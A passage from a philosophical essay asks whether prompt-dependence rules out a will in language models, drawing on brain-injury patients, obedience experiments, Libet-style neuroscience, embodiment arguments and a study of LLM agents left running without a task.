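Both kinds of failure probably occur. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do, but cannot start without a verbal prompt. They have something close to what Davidson called pure intending. The professor seems to have lost the desire to act but kept some ability to start. He said that he had to force himself to get up in the morning, and added, "I do things just because I ought to". Apparently nobody was prompting him. If he did force himself up, he exercised his will with almost no desire. This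 is hard to reconcile with Alvin Goldman's view that a volition is a kind of desire, unless a sense of duty alone counts as a desire.

### Prompted bridge and unprompted counting

A bridge player must bid according to his cards, infer what his partner holds, and decide when to take a risk. The businessman needed someone to stimulate him before he would play, but nobody told him which card to put down. His play meets most of the tests that philosophers have proposed for willed action. He had reasons for each bid, could presumably have stated them, and guided, in Frankfurt's sense, the hand that put down the card. Each bid or play by another player gave him a fresh prompt, which may be why a man who sat idle all day could manage a whole game. Every bridge player gets these prompts, so they don't make the bids any less his.

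Some patients can supply much of an act's content after someone else has started it. *Disrupted auto-activation, dysexecutive and confabulating syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a woman of 78 who, after strokes in both thalami and the right putamen, did nothing unless someone stimulated her strongly. Seven months after the strokes, an examiner gave her one minute each to name as many animals, vegetables, clothes and means of transport as she could. The examiner chose the categories and started the clock, but she had to find every word herself. She named 39 in total, where the average is about 43.

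Some patients who started hardly anything else on their own felt compelled to count, though no one had asked them to. One of Laplane's first patients felt an "absolute necessity" to count until he reached a multiple of nine. Another, lying in bed, could not stop counting the ceiling tiles. Of all their behaviour, this counting looks least like an exercise of will. Later cases showed that the syndrome can occur without compulsions, but the patients who had them show that people can start an act themselves without willing it.

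Someone who thinks a will must start its own acts can reply that the compulsion, not the man, started the counting. This may well be right, but it requires some way of telling the man from his compulsion, since both are in the same head. The obvious candidates are that he could not stop, that he had no reason to count, and that he did not want to be a person who counts tiles. Each of these can be present or absent in a prompted act too. Once one of them decides whether the act is the man's own, who or what started it matters less.

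Unprompted speech can also be less reliable than prompted speech. De Witte and colleagues' patient hardly spoke, but some of what she said unasked was confabulation, false statements she sincerely believed. She remarked in conversation that her husband, who had been dead for 18 years, had not come with her because he disliked hospitals. Her answers on standard tests of naming and comprehension were normal, although she also confabulated under questioning. Treating spontaneous speech as the best sign of a mind at work would mean ranking her remark about her husband above her 39 correct words.

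### People under orders

Healthy people who obey an order can start acts on their own, but they are doing what someone else has told them to do. In the early 1960s the American psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person an electric shock for each wrong answer in a memory test, and to increase the voltage every time. The other person was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the first published version, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the last switch, marked 450 volts. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram explained this by an "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as an instrument of someone else's wishes and no longer feels responsible for what he does.

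Milgram's term "agentic state" is confusing here, because by "agent" he means someone who acts for somebody else, as an estate agent does. A volunteer in this state still reads out the questions, judges the answers and presses the right switch, but he lets the experimenter set the goal. The lawnmower man differed in that he needed someone to get him started.

The behaviour of the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments varied with the situation in ways that suggest judgement. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of them continued to the end, and some pretended to give stronger shocks than they did. Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and found that 70% were ready to go further. The experimenter urged people on with a fixed series of phrases. Only the last, that they had no choice,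 was plainly an order, and Burger and his colleagues later reported that nobody who heard it continued. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher conclude that people obeyed because they believed in the study's scientific purpose and so had adopted its goal as their own. Others doubt that all the volunteers were deceived. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) analysed Milgram's own records and found that people who believed the shocks were painful were less likely to obey. Milgram's results are therefore poor evidence that people stop exercising their own will when they are given an order.

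In 2016, Emilie Caspar, Julia Christensen and colleagues tried to measure how orders affect the experience of acting. Two volunteers took turns pressing keys. One key earned the volunteer pressing it a small payment but gave the other a painful shock or took money from her, and another key did no harm. In some trials the volunteer pressing the keys chose freely, and in others the experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press. A tone followed each press after a fraction of a second, and she estimated the delay. People tend to judge the delay to be shorter when they act voluntarily than when something moves their finger for them, so many psychologists use the estimate as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions. Under orders, the volunteers gave longer estimates, and their brains' electrical response to the tone was weaker. The researchers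 concluded that people under orders may experience their actions as closer to passive movements than to fully voluntary ones.

In 2020, Caspar and other colleagues found the same difference in civilians but not in junior cadets or privates, whose sense of agency by this measure was low even when they chose freely. However, the measure is open to question. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues reported that people who merely watched a replay of their own earlier hand movement in virtual reality shortened their estimates of the delay about as much as people who acted. The estimates may therefore reflect a belief that one event caused another, in which case they would be weak evidence of agency.

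Even if the measure is sound, it does not test whether a person needs a prompt to start. In both conditions the volunteer pressed a key because the next trial had begun. The order changed only which key she pressed. A weak feeling of control is also different from a lack of control, since she could have refused or pressed the other key.

### How far the comparison with a machine holds

The professor who sits silently across the desk until asked a question, and then answers it aptly, behaves much as a chat model does. This comparison helps test the argument that a language model can have no will because it acts only when prompted. If the professor's answers and the businessman's bids are willed, that argument fails as it stands, because the professor and the businessman also act only, or almost only, when prompted.

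These patients' cases do not show that the model has a will. Brain damage took away the patients' ability to act unprompted but left much else intact. A model might lack the same ability for the same reason, or it might lack everything that made the professor's answers his own.

His brain never stopped working. The 13 patients in the dream study slept about as long as healthy people and went through the same sleep stages without being prompted, although six of them lacked sleep spindles, brief bursts of brain activity typical of non-dreaming sleep. Patients say they were thinking "nothing", but a blank mind of that sort is very different from a set of stored numbers. Their bodies still need food and shade, whether or not they feel the need. Patients also usually remember who spoke to them yesterday, whereas a model has to be given a transcript of the conversation.

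A more serious problem is that all the patients had acted unprompted before they fell ill. The professor knew his subject because he had got up at three in the morning to work on it, and his sense of what he ought to do came from the same years. One could argue that his prompted acts are willed only because they draw on aims he formed when he still started things himself. Testing this would require someone who had the damage from birth, never started anything, learned everything at other people's urging, and still came to play bridge well. None of the patients described here meets these conditions. Even the youngest, the woman on the beach, was 18 or 19 when she fell ill. The cases therefore cannot show that something that has never acted unprompted could have a will.

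But it is not clear why a history of unprompted acts should be the deciding factor. The businessman can bid because he learned bridge, and he could have learned it from a teacher who set him every exercise. Few people would then deny that his bids were his own. He needs his past only for his knowledge of the game and perhaps a wish to win. The patients don't help to show whether training can give a model anything like that wish, which is the question about desire discussed in earlier sections.

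In one respect, an agent loop depends less on prompts than some patients do. A loop can carry a task through dozens of calls after a single message, while the salesman stopped whatever he was doing as soon as other people left him alone. Hardly anyone would infer that the loop therefore has more of a will than he did. So persistence without further prompting from people is not a good measure of will either, at least when a program, rather than the agent's own concern, keeps the agent going.

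### What the patients do to each position

These cases count most against the view that a will must start each of its acts. Its defenders would have to say that the lawnmower man did not will his mowing because his son spoke first. They could instead claim that a will must belong to a being that can start acts, even if it doesn't start this one. This might work for LD. Riveros and colleagues think that the parts of his brain that serve motivation were injured but not dead, so perhaps he had the ability all along and could not use it. The claim works less well for the professor, whose condition did not change in seven years, although he could still force himself out of bed.

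Steward can accept these cases, because she asks whether an agent could have acted otherwise at the time, and being prompted doesn't rule that out. The hours between prompts are harder for her to explain, because she holds that an animal settles what its body does throughout its waking life. It is unclear whether the young woman on the bench was settling, minute by minute, that she would stay there. Either she could have stood up at any point and never used that power all day, or she had a two-way power over her legs only when someone spoke to her. Steward could reply that the voice gave her an opportunity she otherwise lacked, but the bench, her legs and the way home were the same before anyone spoke.

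Carchidi and the anonymous preprint on creativity both rely partly on a speaker's ability to begin a conversation unasked. The retired teacher's answer about her nephew is a problem for both arguments. It was new, it fitted the question, and it compared how she felt with how she would once have felt. No obvious rule links the question to the answer. If her answer was creative in Chomsky's sense, then a speaker who rarely or never begins a conversation can still use language creatively. Both arguments can appeal to what she used to be able to do, but that appeal faces the difficulties just described. The evidence is also thin, since the clinical reports give only a few sentences of conversation and none measures how varied the patients' answers are.

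The prompted acts pose no problem for Davidson, Anscombe and Frankfurt, because none of them requires an agent to start an act unprompted. Mr. M's failure to kick at the bottom of the pool is harder for Davidson to explain. If Mr. M wanted to live and believed that a few kicks would save him, that desire and belief gave him an excellent reason to kick, yet he did not. Davidson's account covers what makes an act intentional once it occurs, and it need not imply that every good reason leads to an act. Davidson could also deny that Mr. M wanted to live just then. Neither answer explains what difference it made for Mr. M to see his daughter.

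These cases weaken the link between being alive and acting, although enactivists can point out that all these people are alive and that a prompt works on them because it reaches a body with needs. The young woman's skin was burning, which was bad for her by any standard her body sets, but she stayed where she was. Mr. M's wife believed that he would have starved without her. A body can keep repairing its cells and healing its burns while the person does nothing to protect it, so a living thing's needs do not by themselves produce the actions that would meet them.

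## Whether the brain separates self-started from triggered action

The man with the lawnmower could mow once his son told him to, but he could not start on his own. Cases like his suggest that the brain has separate mechanisms for starting an act unprompted and for responding to a signal. If it does, philosophers who hold that a will must start its own acts could point to a physical boundary between willed and unwilled acts, and so could those who follow Chomsky in contrasting freely produced speech with behaviour controlled by a stimulus. Neuroscientists have studied self-started movement since the 1960s, and they disagree about whether such a boundary exists.

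### How experiments define a self-started act

Psychologists usually present a stimulus and measure the response. They can't study a self-started act this way, because by definition no stimulus produces it. Instead, they let a volunteer decide part of the act. They may fix the movement and let her choose when to make it, or fix the moment and let her choose which of two buttons to press. For comparison, they use a signal to specify that part, such as a light that means "press now" or an arrow pointing to the left button.

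A volunteer who chooses when to press a button starts without a prompt, but the experimenter has decided what she will do. A volunteer who chooses between buttons at a signal is prompted to start but decides part of what she does. In both cases the experimenter sets the goal, and the volunteer usually has no reason to prefer one moment or one button over another. A guest who gets up to close a window, by contrast, has a reason to do that and to do it then.

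### Libet's clock

In 1965 Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke reported that a slow change in voltage over the scalp, the readiness potential, begins about a second before a self-paced movement. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked whether people are aware of wanting to move that early. Students watched a spot of light circle a screen once every 2.56 seconds. After one full circle, they flicked the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. They then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. The researchers had told most of them "to let the urge to act appear on its own at any time", without planning.

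The readiness potential is too faint to measure in a single trial, so Libet and colleagues averaged recordings from five students over series of 40 movements. On average, the students reported becoming aware of wanting to move 204 milliseconds before the muscle became active. In the main group of series with no reported planning, the readiness potential began 535 milliseconds before the muscle activity, about a third of a second before the reported awareness. When the students had planned some of the movements, it began more than a second before the muscle activity. The researchers concluded that the brain can begin a spontaneous voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding on it.

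The students' reports were not exact. They placed their awareness of actually moving 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active, and they placed a faint pulse to the hand 47 milliseconds too early. These errors are too small to explain the whole gap. A more serious problem is the assumption that the act begins when the readiness potential does.

The movements were also more prompted than the word "spontaneous" suggests. Each trial opened with a tone, and the students moved because someone had asked them to. The researchers worried that the need to blink might become "a controlling 'external' factor", so they told the students that they could blink and then wait for the spot to go round again. But the need to blink arises inside the body, so by "external" they must have meant something like outside the will. The researchers therefore assumed a distinction between the will and other causes,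 and their experiment could not be evidence for it.

### Two routes to the muscles

In *The Neurocognitive Bases of Human Volition* (2019), the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard describes two ways to distinguish self-started from triggered action. One treats them as separate routes to action, and the other puts all actions on a single scale with reflexes at one end. He suggests that the difference may only be how directly causes lead to the act. A tap below the kneecap produces a kick at once, whereas a vote depends on what the candidates have done, what their parties promise, and even where their names appear on the ballot. The voter is also responding to the outside world, but no single event triggers her vote. Someone who crosses the road when the light turns green is somewhere in between, because the light affects when she steps off the kerb, but she crosses only if she wants to get to the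 other side.

Haggard lists several other features of volition, including responsiveness to reasons, a goal, and awareness of acting. He doubts that any one of them is necessary, but thinks several together may be enough. When a guest closes a window at her host's request, her action has most of these features.

The anatomy gives some support to the idea of two routes. Both lead to the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the spinal cord. The medial route runs from the basal ganglia and the front of the brain through the pre-supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. The lateral route carries information from the senses through the parietal lobe to the premotor cortex, on the brain's outer side, and guides movements such as reaching for a cup. Brain scans show more activity in the pre-supplementary motor area when people choose when to move than when they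 make a similar movement in response to a signal.

However, the two routes overlap. In monkeys choosing between equally rewarding options, cells in the parietal lobe, which belongs to the route for triggered action, seem to encode the choice. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation* reports that activity builds up in sensory and association areas, as well as motor ones, before self-started movements.

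The medial areas also respond to outside events, including ones that people don't notice. For *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action*, D'Ostilio and Garraux (2012) flashed arrows too briefly for volunteers to see. Even on the 40% of trials where volunteers had to do nothing, the arrows produced more activity in the medial areas than a neutral sign did. Other researchers have found that unseen arrows can influence which button people press when they are free to choose. An experimenter who didn't know about the arrow would classify such a press as self-started, and so would the person who made it. Spinoza suspected that people feel free because they don't know the causes of what they do, and he was right in at least these cases.

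### Parkinson's disease and outside cues

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that supply the basal ganglia with dopamine, which reduces the signals that reach the medial route. Patients move less often and more slowly, but outside events can help them. D'Ostilio and Garraux mention patients who can barely move but may suddenly run in an emergency. Many patients also walk better with lines across the floor to step over or a regular beat to follow. A common explanation is that the cue lets the lateral route do what the medial route no longer does well. As in auto-activation deficit, patients can lose the ability to start an act but still be able to carry it out.

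The effect of an emergency has another possible explanation. According to D'Ostilio and Garraux, Pietro Mazzoni and colleagues proposed that the loss of dopamine changes how the brain weighs the effort of moving fast against the benefits. A fire would then help by making speed worth the effort, not by sending the command along a different route. This explains the running well, but it is less clear why lines on the floor should help, since stepping over them brings no benefit.

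The cues can also be internal. In 1996 Meg Morris and colleagues found that patients took steps of nearly normal length when they followed markers on the floor, and also when they concentrated on taking long steps. In both cases, the cue helped patients carry out an aim they already had, such as crossing the room.

### The dispute over "internal" causes

In the 1980s the British neuroscientist Richard Passingham argued that self-started and triggered actions take separate routes in the brain. Some of the best evidence came from monkeys that he and his colleagues trained to raise an arm for a peanut. After damage to the medial areas, the monkeys seldom did this at their own pace, but they could still do it in response to a tone. The movement and the reward were the same in both cases, so the tone probably explains the difference. In 2010 Passingham, Sara Bengtsson and Hakwan Lau defended the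 idea that the medial frontal cortex has a special role in self-generated action, and linked the same region to people's ability to reflect on their own performance.

Parashkev Nachev and Masud Husain replied that this relied on a "fallacy of the 'internal'". In two of Haggard's examples, the cause is internal but the act is not a clear case of volition: a sudden pain in the abdomen makes a man double up and clutch his stomach, and extreme thirst can make someone feel compelled to reach for water. A vote is a much clearer case, yet it has many external causes. So the location of a cause does not tell us whether an act is willed.

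The extra activity in the brain scans may instead reflect the work of choosing when to press. A volunteer has to keep track of what she did before, avoid falling into a rhythm, and pick one moment when nothing favours it over another. This explanation fits the monkeys less well, because they only had to raise an arm when they wanted a peanut. Passingham's evidence therefore supports the view that the brain needs different things for self-paced and signalled movements. It does not show that self-paced movements lack outside causes, since the monkeys raised their arms because people had trained them with peanuts.

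In 2011 Friederike Schüür and Haggard asked what self-generated actions are. A volunteer told to press a button "whenever you like" is following an instruction, and if she never pressed it, the experimenter would think she had misunderstood. Some critics say the only truly voluntary act in such experiments is agreeing to take part. Schüür and Haggard answered, as Haggard later summarised it, that an internally generated action is related to many things rather than coming from nothing. This makes self-generation a matter of degree, because an act can depend on more or fewer things.

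Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) designed a fairer comparison in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*. Volunteers waited for a target to appear and could press a key to skip the wait, so they had some reason to act when they did. In another block, the experimenters told them when to skip, matching the frequency and timing of the self-chosen skips. Electrical activity in the brain became less variable from trial to trial before both kinds of skip, but the change was larger before the self-chosen ones. The researchers took this as a sign of a consistent preparation process.

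This is better evidence of a difference than a comparison between a free choice and a sudden signal with different timing. But people can prepare for a movement more easily when they choose its timing than when they wait for somebody else's signal. The result may therefore reflect how well they had prepared, and people can also prepare carefully for a prompted act, as a sprinter does before the starting gun.

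### A fluctuation that reaches a threshold

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, questioned the assumption behind Libet's conclusion. They proposed that activity in the movement system is always drifting up and down, and that a person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. In their model, the level of activity *x* changes over each short step of time by

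Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here Δ*t* is the length of the step, a thousandth of a second. *I* is a constant push towards moving, which represents the volunteer's knowledge that she is supposed to move soon. The leak, *k*, pulls the level down more strongly the higher it gets. *ξ* is a random number drawn at each step from a bell curve centred on zero, and *c* sets the size of these random kicks. The kicks are multiplied by the square root of Δ*t* because they partly cancel out, so their combined effect grows more slowly than time.

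The researchers set *c* at 0.1 and fitted the other values to how long volunteers waited before pressing a button, which gave 0.11 for *I*, 0.5 for *k*, and 0.298 for the threshold. The push and the leak balance when *x* is 0.11 ÷ 0.5 = 0.22. Without the random kicks, the level would level off at 0.22, below the threshold, and the volunteer would never move. The kicks typically shift it about 0.1 above or below 0.22, so it eventually crosses 0.298.

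With the same values, the model also matched the early part of the readiness potential well. Random drift can look like a steady build-up. For example, if a river's level wanders up and down and occasionally floods a road, the average of the levels recorded before each flood will rise smoothly, because the river must have risen to reach the road. That average leaves out the many similar rises that ended without a flood. Researchers make the same selection when they average brain activity backwards from each movement.

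Schurger and colleagues tested the model by interrupting people. Volunteers could press a button whenever they liked, but had to press it at once if they heard a click. If activity is always drifting, it should sometimes be near the threshold when a click comes, and those responses should be faster. In 13 volunteers, the fastest third of responses followed a more negative voltage than the slowest third, and the difference was present before the click. The volunteers couldn't predict the click, so they could not have been preparing for it. The researchers also excluded the roughly 4% of trials in which people said they had been about to move anyway.

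On this model, a so-called unprompted act starts when activity crosses the threshold, not when the readiness potential begins. The crossing comes about 150 milliseconds before the button press, close to when people say they first felt the urge. If so, Libet's volunteers had not unconsciously decided any earlier. The model also implies that the exact moment is not chosen for a reason. In an example from Schurger and colleagues, someone reading a newspaper with a cup of coffee within reach will take a sip sooner or later, but a fluctuation may determine whether she reaches now or half a second later.

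The term *I* matters most for the question of prompting because it comes from the experimenter's request and takes the level to 0.22, nearly three quarters of the way to the threshold of 0.298. If *I* were zero, the level would hover around zero and seldom reach the threshold. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) likewise argue, in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, that the constant push contributes more than the noise, and that the evidence for the noise is so far indirect. So even in a model designed to explain acts without a cue, an earlier prompt supplies much of the push toward the act.

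Schurger and colleagues said their results show only that the readiness potential could reflect random fluctuations, not that it does. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) later replaced the independent random kicks with noise that changes slowly, as activity in real brains does. In 2024 Jake Gavenas and colleagues built a network of simulated neurons whose own fluctuations produced ramps about two seconds before a threshold crossing. The model predicted that neurons that ramp together would already have had related firing patterns, and recordings from single neurons in people confirmed this.

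Other evidence suggests that the build-up isn't pure noise. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* reports that activity across the cortex predicted when mice would pull a lever for water, usually three to five seconds beforehand. To reproduce the results on skipping, Khalighinejad and colleagues had to assume that noise decreases before a self-chosen act. These findings count against a model that relies on random fluctuations alone, but they don't show that the brain has decided several seconds early, because activity can predict an action better than chance even if the action might still not happen.

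### Fruit flies in a featureless arena

Unlike the volunteers in these experiments, the fruit flies that Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) studied in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* had no instructions. The researchers glued each fly to a small hook and let it fly on the spot for 30 minutes inside an evenly lit white drum, while an instrument measured its attempts to turn left or right. Nothing the fly did changed what it saw. If its turns were only responses to stimuli, it should have had no reason to turn at any particular moment, but the 13 flies in the white drum kept turning.

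One explanation is random noise in the fly's brain. The simplest kind would make a turn equally likely at every moment, but Maye and colleagues found too many long intervals between turns to fit this pattern. They also rejected more complicated random processes, including one whose average rate varied at random. Shuffling the order of the intervals removed some of the structure in the data, so the timing of a fly's turns depended partly on its earlier turns. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* also reports that the flies' behaviour without stimuli was low in randomness.

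The turns best matched the behaviour of an unstable system, in which tiny differences in the starting state soon lead to large differences in behaviour, as in the weather. Maye and colleagues call this mechanism an initiator, and suggest that it evolved because unpredictable behaviour is useful. For example, a male house fly chasing a female copies her turns about 30 milliseconds later, and could cut her off if he could predict her next turn. The researchers conclude that even flies have genuine spontaneity, and compare it to voluntariness.

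The experiment is good evidence that an animal's brain can begin movements without a stimulus for each one, but much weaker evidence of a will. Maye and colleagues say that the initiator is largely deterministic, and by "indeterminate" behaviour they mean only that nobody can predict it exactly. The fly's past may still have fixed every turn, so its turns don't show a two-way power. Its surroundings also had some effect, because flies start to fly when their feet lose contact with the ground. Hanging a fly from a hook can therefore trigger the flight during which it makes its unprompted turns.

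### Kind, degree and will

The brain has partly separate routes for self-paced movement and movement triggered by a signal, and damage can affect one more than the other. To that extent, the two mechanisms differ in kind. But a single act can use both, and the causes of different acts seem to differ in degree. A knee jerk depends almost entirely on one recent event, while a vote depends on a great many events over years. Most of what people do falls somewhere between the two.

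These experiments don't establish the distinction that either philosophical position needs. Those who think a will must start its own acts need to show that some acts have no sufficient source outside the agent. The experiments show only that an act can occur without an immediate signal, and in the human studies even that act depended on a request. Those who follow Chomsky need acts that are appropriate as well as free of stimulus control. A flick of the wrist at an arbitrary moment may be free of stimulus control, but its timing can't be appropriate, because no moment suits the situation better than another.

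Spontaneous activity is not enough for will. The heart's pacemaker cells start each beat without a signal from the brain, and a transplanted heart keeps beating in the recipient, but nobody wills a heartbeat. Adding random fluctuation to a machine would not give it a will either, just as random sampling does not give a language model one.

An act can be willed even if a random fluctuation in the brain determined when it began. A woman reading a newspaper sips her coffee because she wants it. She put the cup within reach, and she will put it down again if the coffee is too hot. These facts make the sip intentional, and they would still hold if her husband had prompted it by telling her that the coffee was getting cold. Unlike a model's stored weights, her brain may also start a movement without a prompt. That makes her less dependent on prompts, but her wish for coffee explains why she reaches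 for the cup and not for something else.

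## Whether a body or a clock would make the difference

A person has a body that gets thirsty and a brain that never stops working. A language model has neither, and people often give one of these differences as the reason it has no will. Engineers can approximate a body by connecting the model to a robot, and constant activity by adding a timer that keeps calling it. If either addition would give a will to a system that had none, its dependence on prompts was only a symptom of lacking a body or constant activity.

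### A moving body and a living body

When people say that a language model has no body, they can mean that it lacks a sensorimotor body or that it lacks a living one. A sensorimotor body has sensors and moving parts, so what it does affects what it senses next. A living body builds and repairs itself, and dies if it fails to. A welding robot has a sensorimotor body that isn't alive, while a cat's body is both sensorimotor and living.

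Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models have either a sensorimotor body or a living one. They allow that, in a looser sense, a model has a textual body, the writing it learned from, and a computational body, the energy-intensive machines that run it. But every program has a computational body, so critics can't mean that models lack this kind. Barandiaran and Almendros add that engineers now use the same kind of network to control robots, though it is too early to judge how well this works. Models can therefore have sensorimotor bodies, but nobody knows how to give a model a living body.

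### The robot reply

Some critics of Searle's Chinese room agreed that a man who matches symbols in a closed room doesn't understand them, but they thought this was because he had no contact with the world outside. They proposed putting a computer inside a robot with a television camera and arms and legs that the program controls. The symbol for a hamburger would then be connected to hamburgers, because the robot could see one and pick it up.

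Searle answered in 1980 by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He still only matches shapes according to the rulebook. He added that his critics had conceded his main point, since they now held that understanding required causal connections with the world as well as rules for handling symbols.

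Searle is convincing about the man but, as with the closed room, his critics can say that the whole system understands. Barandiaran and Almendros give another reason to distrust the thought experiment. They estimate that GPT-3 needs about 350 trillion arithmetical operations to summarise a 1,750-token essay in 250 tokens. A person who took ten seconds over each operation and worked forty hours a week would need about 500 million years. If a man did the robot's computation by hand, the robot would never pick up the hamburger, so when we picture him at work, we aren't picturing a robot that copes with its surroundings. Searle can reply that speed makes no difference in principle. That may be true, but his argument relies on what seems obvious when we imagine the man, and we can't imagine him working on that scale.

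The robot's camera never stops sending symbols, so its program would run all day, but Searle's objection would be just as strong. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree with him about programs, but they think a model's states can be about the world without a camera. A sensorimotor body settles the question only for those who agree with Harnad that symbols are connected to things by a system's ability to pick those things out through its senses.

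### Thinkers without senses

In the eleventh century the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man whom God creates all at once, fully grown and floating in empty space. A veil covers his eyes, no air presses on his skin, and his limbs don't touch one another. Avicenna thought this man would be aware that he existed without being aware of any part of his body, and took this as a sign that the self is not the body.

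One can object that people are often aware of a thing without knowing what it is. A child can know that she has a headache without having heard of nerves, even if the headache depends on them. Similarly, Avicenna's floating man might be a living body without knowing it. But the example still matters for prompting, because if Avicenna is right about what the man would notice, he has a thought about something without being prompted by anything outside him or any feeling in his body.

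David Chalmers argues more generally in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023) that there could be a pure thinker, a being that can think but not sense. Such a being might do arithmetic or reflect on its own existence. He concludes that a language model's lack of senses does not by itself show that it can't think. Philosophers who hold that all our ideas begin in the senses will ask where a pure thinker got its idea of number if it had never encountered anything to count. Chalmers can answer that it might have had the idea from the start, just as Avicenna's man is fully grown from the start. If one accepts this answer, it shows that a pure thinker is possible, but not that training on text produces one.

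Thinking is also different from willing. On Ginet's account, every volition is a volition to exert some part of the body, so a pure thinker could have none. But a woman who sets out to multiply 17 by 24 in her head is doing something, and she can give up halfway. If that counts as exercising her will, a pure thinker could have a will too.

### People who cannot move

People with locked-in syndrome are the nearest real cases, though they have lost movement but not sensation. The usual cause is a stroke in the brainstem, and often they can only blink and move their eyes up and down. The French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby had such a stroke in 1995 and wrote a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997), by blinking his left eye. An assistant recited the alphabet with the most common letters first, and he blinked when she reached the one he wanted.

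Bauby couldn't add a letter to the book until his assistant began reciting, so each letter had a prompted start. But he had composed and memorised his sentences before she arrived, and he was the one who wanted to write a book. His case is strong evidence that expressing a will takes very little movement. It is weaker evidence about whether a will could exist without a body, since Bauby was alive, could hear and feel, and had moved freely for over forty years.

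Some paralysed people lose even their eye movements. In 2008 Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer suggested that their goal-directed thinking might die out because nothing they want has any effect. If so, people would need some power over the world to keep a will, though not necessarily at every moment. But in 2022 Ujwal Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues reported on a man with motor neurone disease who could no longer communicate with his eyes. He used electrodes in his brain to spell out sentences, including requests about his care. One case can't establish what happens to everyone in this condition, but it shows that a person can still have goals after losing all voluntary movement.

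### An idle robot and a dried tardigrade

A welding robot has the sensorimotor body that Bauby had mostly lost. While it waits for the next car, its controller keeps reading the position of each joint, so it is more active at rest than a stored language model. When the car arrives, a sensor starts the arm. Hardly anyone thinks that the robot wills the weld, because it has no interest in whether the car holds together. With a language model as its controller, the robot might cope better with a misplaced door, but the arm and sensors would do nothing to make the weld its own aim.

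A dried tardigrade is the opposite case. Tardigrades are animals, usually less than a millimetre long, that live in moss and other damp places. As the moss dries, a tardigrade pulls in its legs, contracts into a barrel shape and loses almost all its water. Biologists can then detect no metabolism. It can stay like this for years and still walk again within hours of getting wet. While dry, it is as inert as a chat model between messages, and it too depends on an outside event to start.

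Drying stops the self-sustaining processes that make a tardigrade an agent in the enactivist sense. Enactivists can therefore say that it isn't an agent while dry and becomes one again when wet. This seems right, but if the same animal can be an agent before and after a complete stop, then a complete stop between prompts doesn't show that a language model isn't an agent while it runs. To distinguish the two cases, enactivists have to rely on what happens after the restart. The tardigrade repairs the damage from drying and looks for food, while the model produces a reply that does nothing to keep it going.

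A dormant bacterial spore can also keep a tally of events around it without any metabolism, whereas messages leave a model's weights unchanged. In 2022 Kaito Kikuchi, Gürol Süel and colleagues reported that a spore of *Bacillus subtilis* releases some of its stored potassium whenever a brief pulse of nutrients reaches it, and revives after enough pulses. But few people would call this tally a decision, and a programmer could easily add a counter to a chat model.

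### Whether a body is a constant source of prompts

One argument would remove the contrast between people and inert systems altogether:

1. A living creature's body constantly sends it signals, such as hunger, an itch or a full bladder.
2. These signals set off what it does.
3. So no embodied creature ever acts unprompted.

Aristotle also argued that animals only seem to start moving from rest, and that something in their bodies or surroundings prompts them. A defender of language models can take this to mean that people wait for prompts too, but get them more often. It also lets someone who thinks a body is essential argue that a body provides the prompts a model has to get from its users.

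As with the patients' dreams, the conclusion depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Hunger may prompt the brain, but it doesn't prompt the whole animal, because it arises inside the animal. A comparison between people and machines must draw the boundary the same way for both, so anyone who counts hunger as part of the person should be ready to count a timer as part of the assistant.

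The second step is also too strong. The young woman on the beach felt the sun burning her but stayed where she was, so a signal from the body isn't enough to produce an act. Bodily signals also don't explain much of what people do when they have little else to respond to. In the early 1950s psychologists at McGill University in Montreal paid students to lie in a small room for as long as they could, wearing goggles that let in only blurred light and cuffs over their hands. In 1954 William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott reported that the students at first thought about their studies or personal problems. Later they found it hard to concentrate, and many began to hallucinate. Few lasted more than two or three days. Their bodies were still sending signals, such as itches, but those signals don't explain why the students thought about their studies.

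So the argument shows at most that embodied creatures are prompted to start acting, not that their bodies supply the content or goal of everything they do. It also leaves out a difference between hunger and a user's message. Hunger usually indicates that the creature itself needs something, whereas a request for a restaurant booking indicates that the user does. If a living body gives an agent something a model lacks, it is needs of its own rather than more prompts.

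### Agents without a task

A clock could keep a model running when no user needs anything from it. To see what a model does then, Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, built a program that called the model again as soon as it finished a response and gave it its earlier messages and plans. The model could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly and didn't start conversations. Its instructions included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each, for ten cycles per run.

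All 18 runs produced organised activity, which Szeider sorted into three patterns. Seven agents carried out projects. One, running on OpenAI's o3, extended a method that finds good routes by imitating ants' scent trails, adding a second scent to mark routes to avoid. It wrote a program to test the idea and, though it couldn't run the program, found four faults by working through it step by step. Four agents ran experiments on themselves. One, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability, but it began by reading its notes. The remaining seven wrote philosophy about their own nature.

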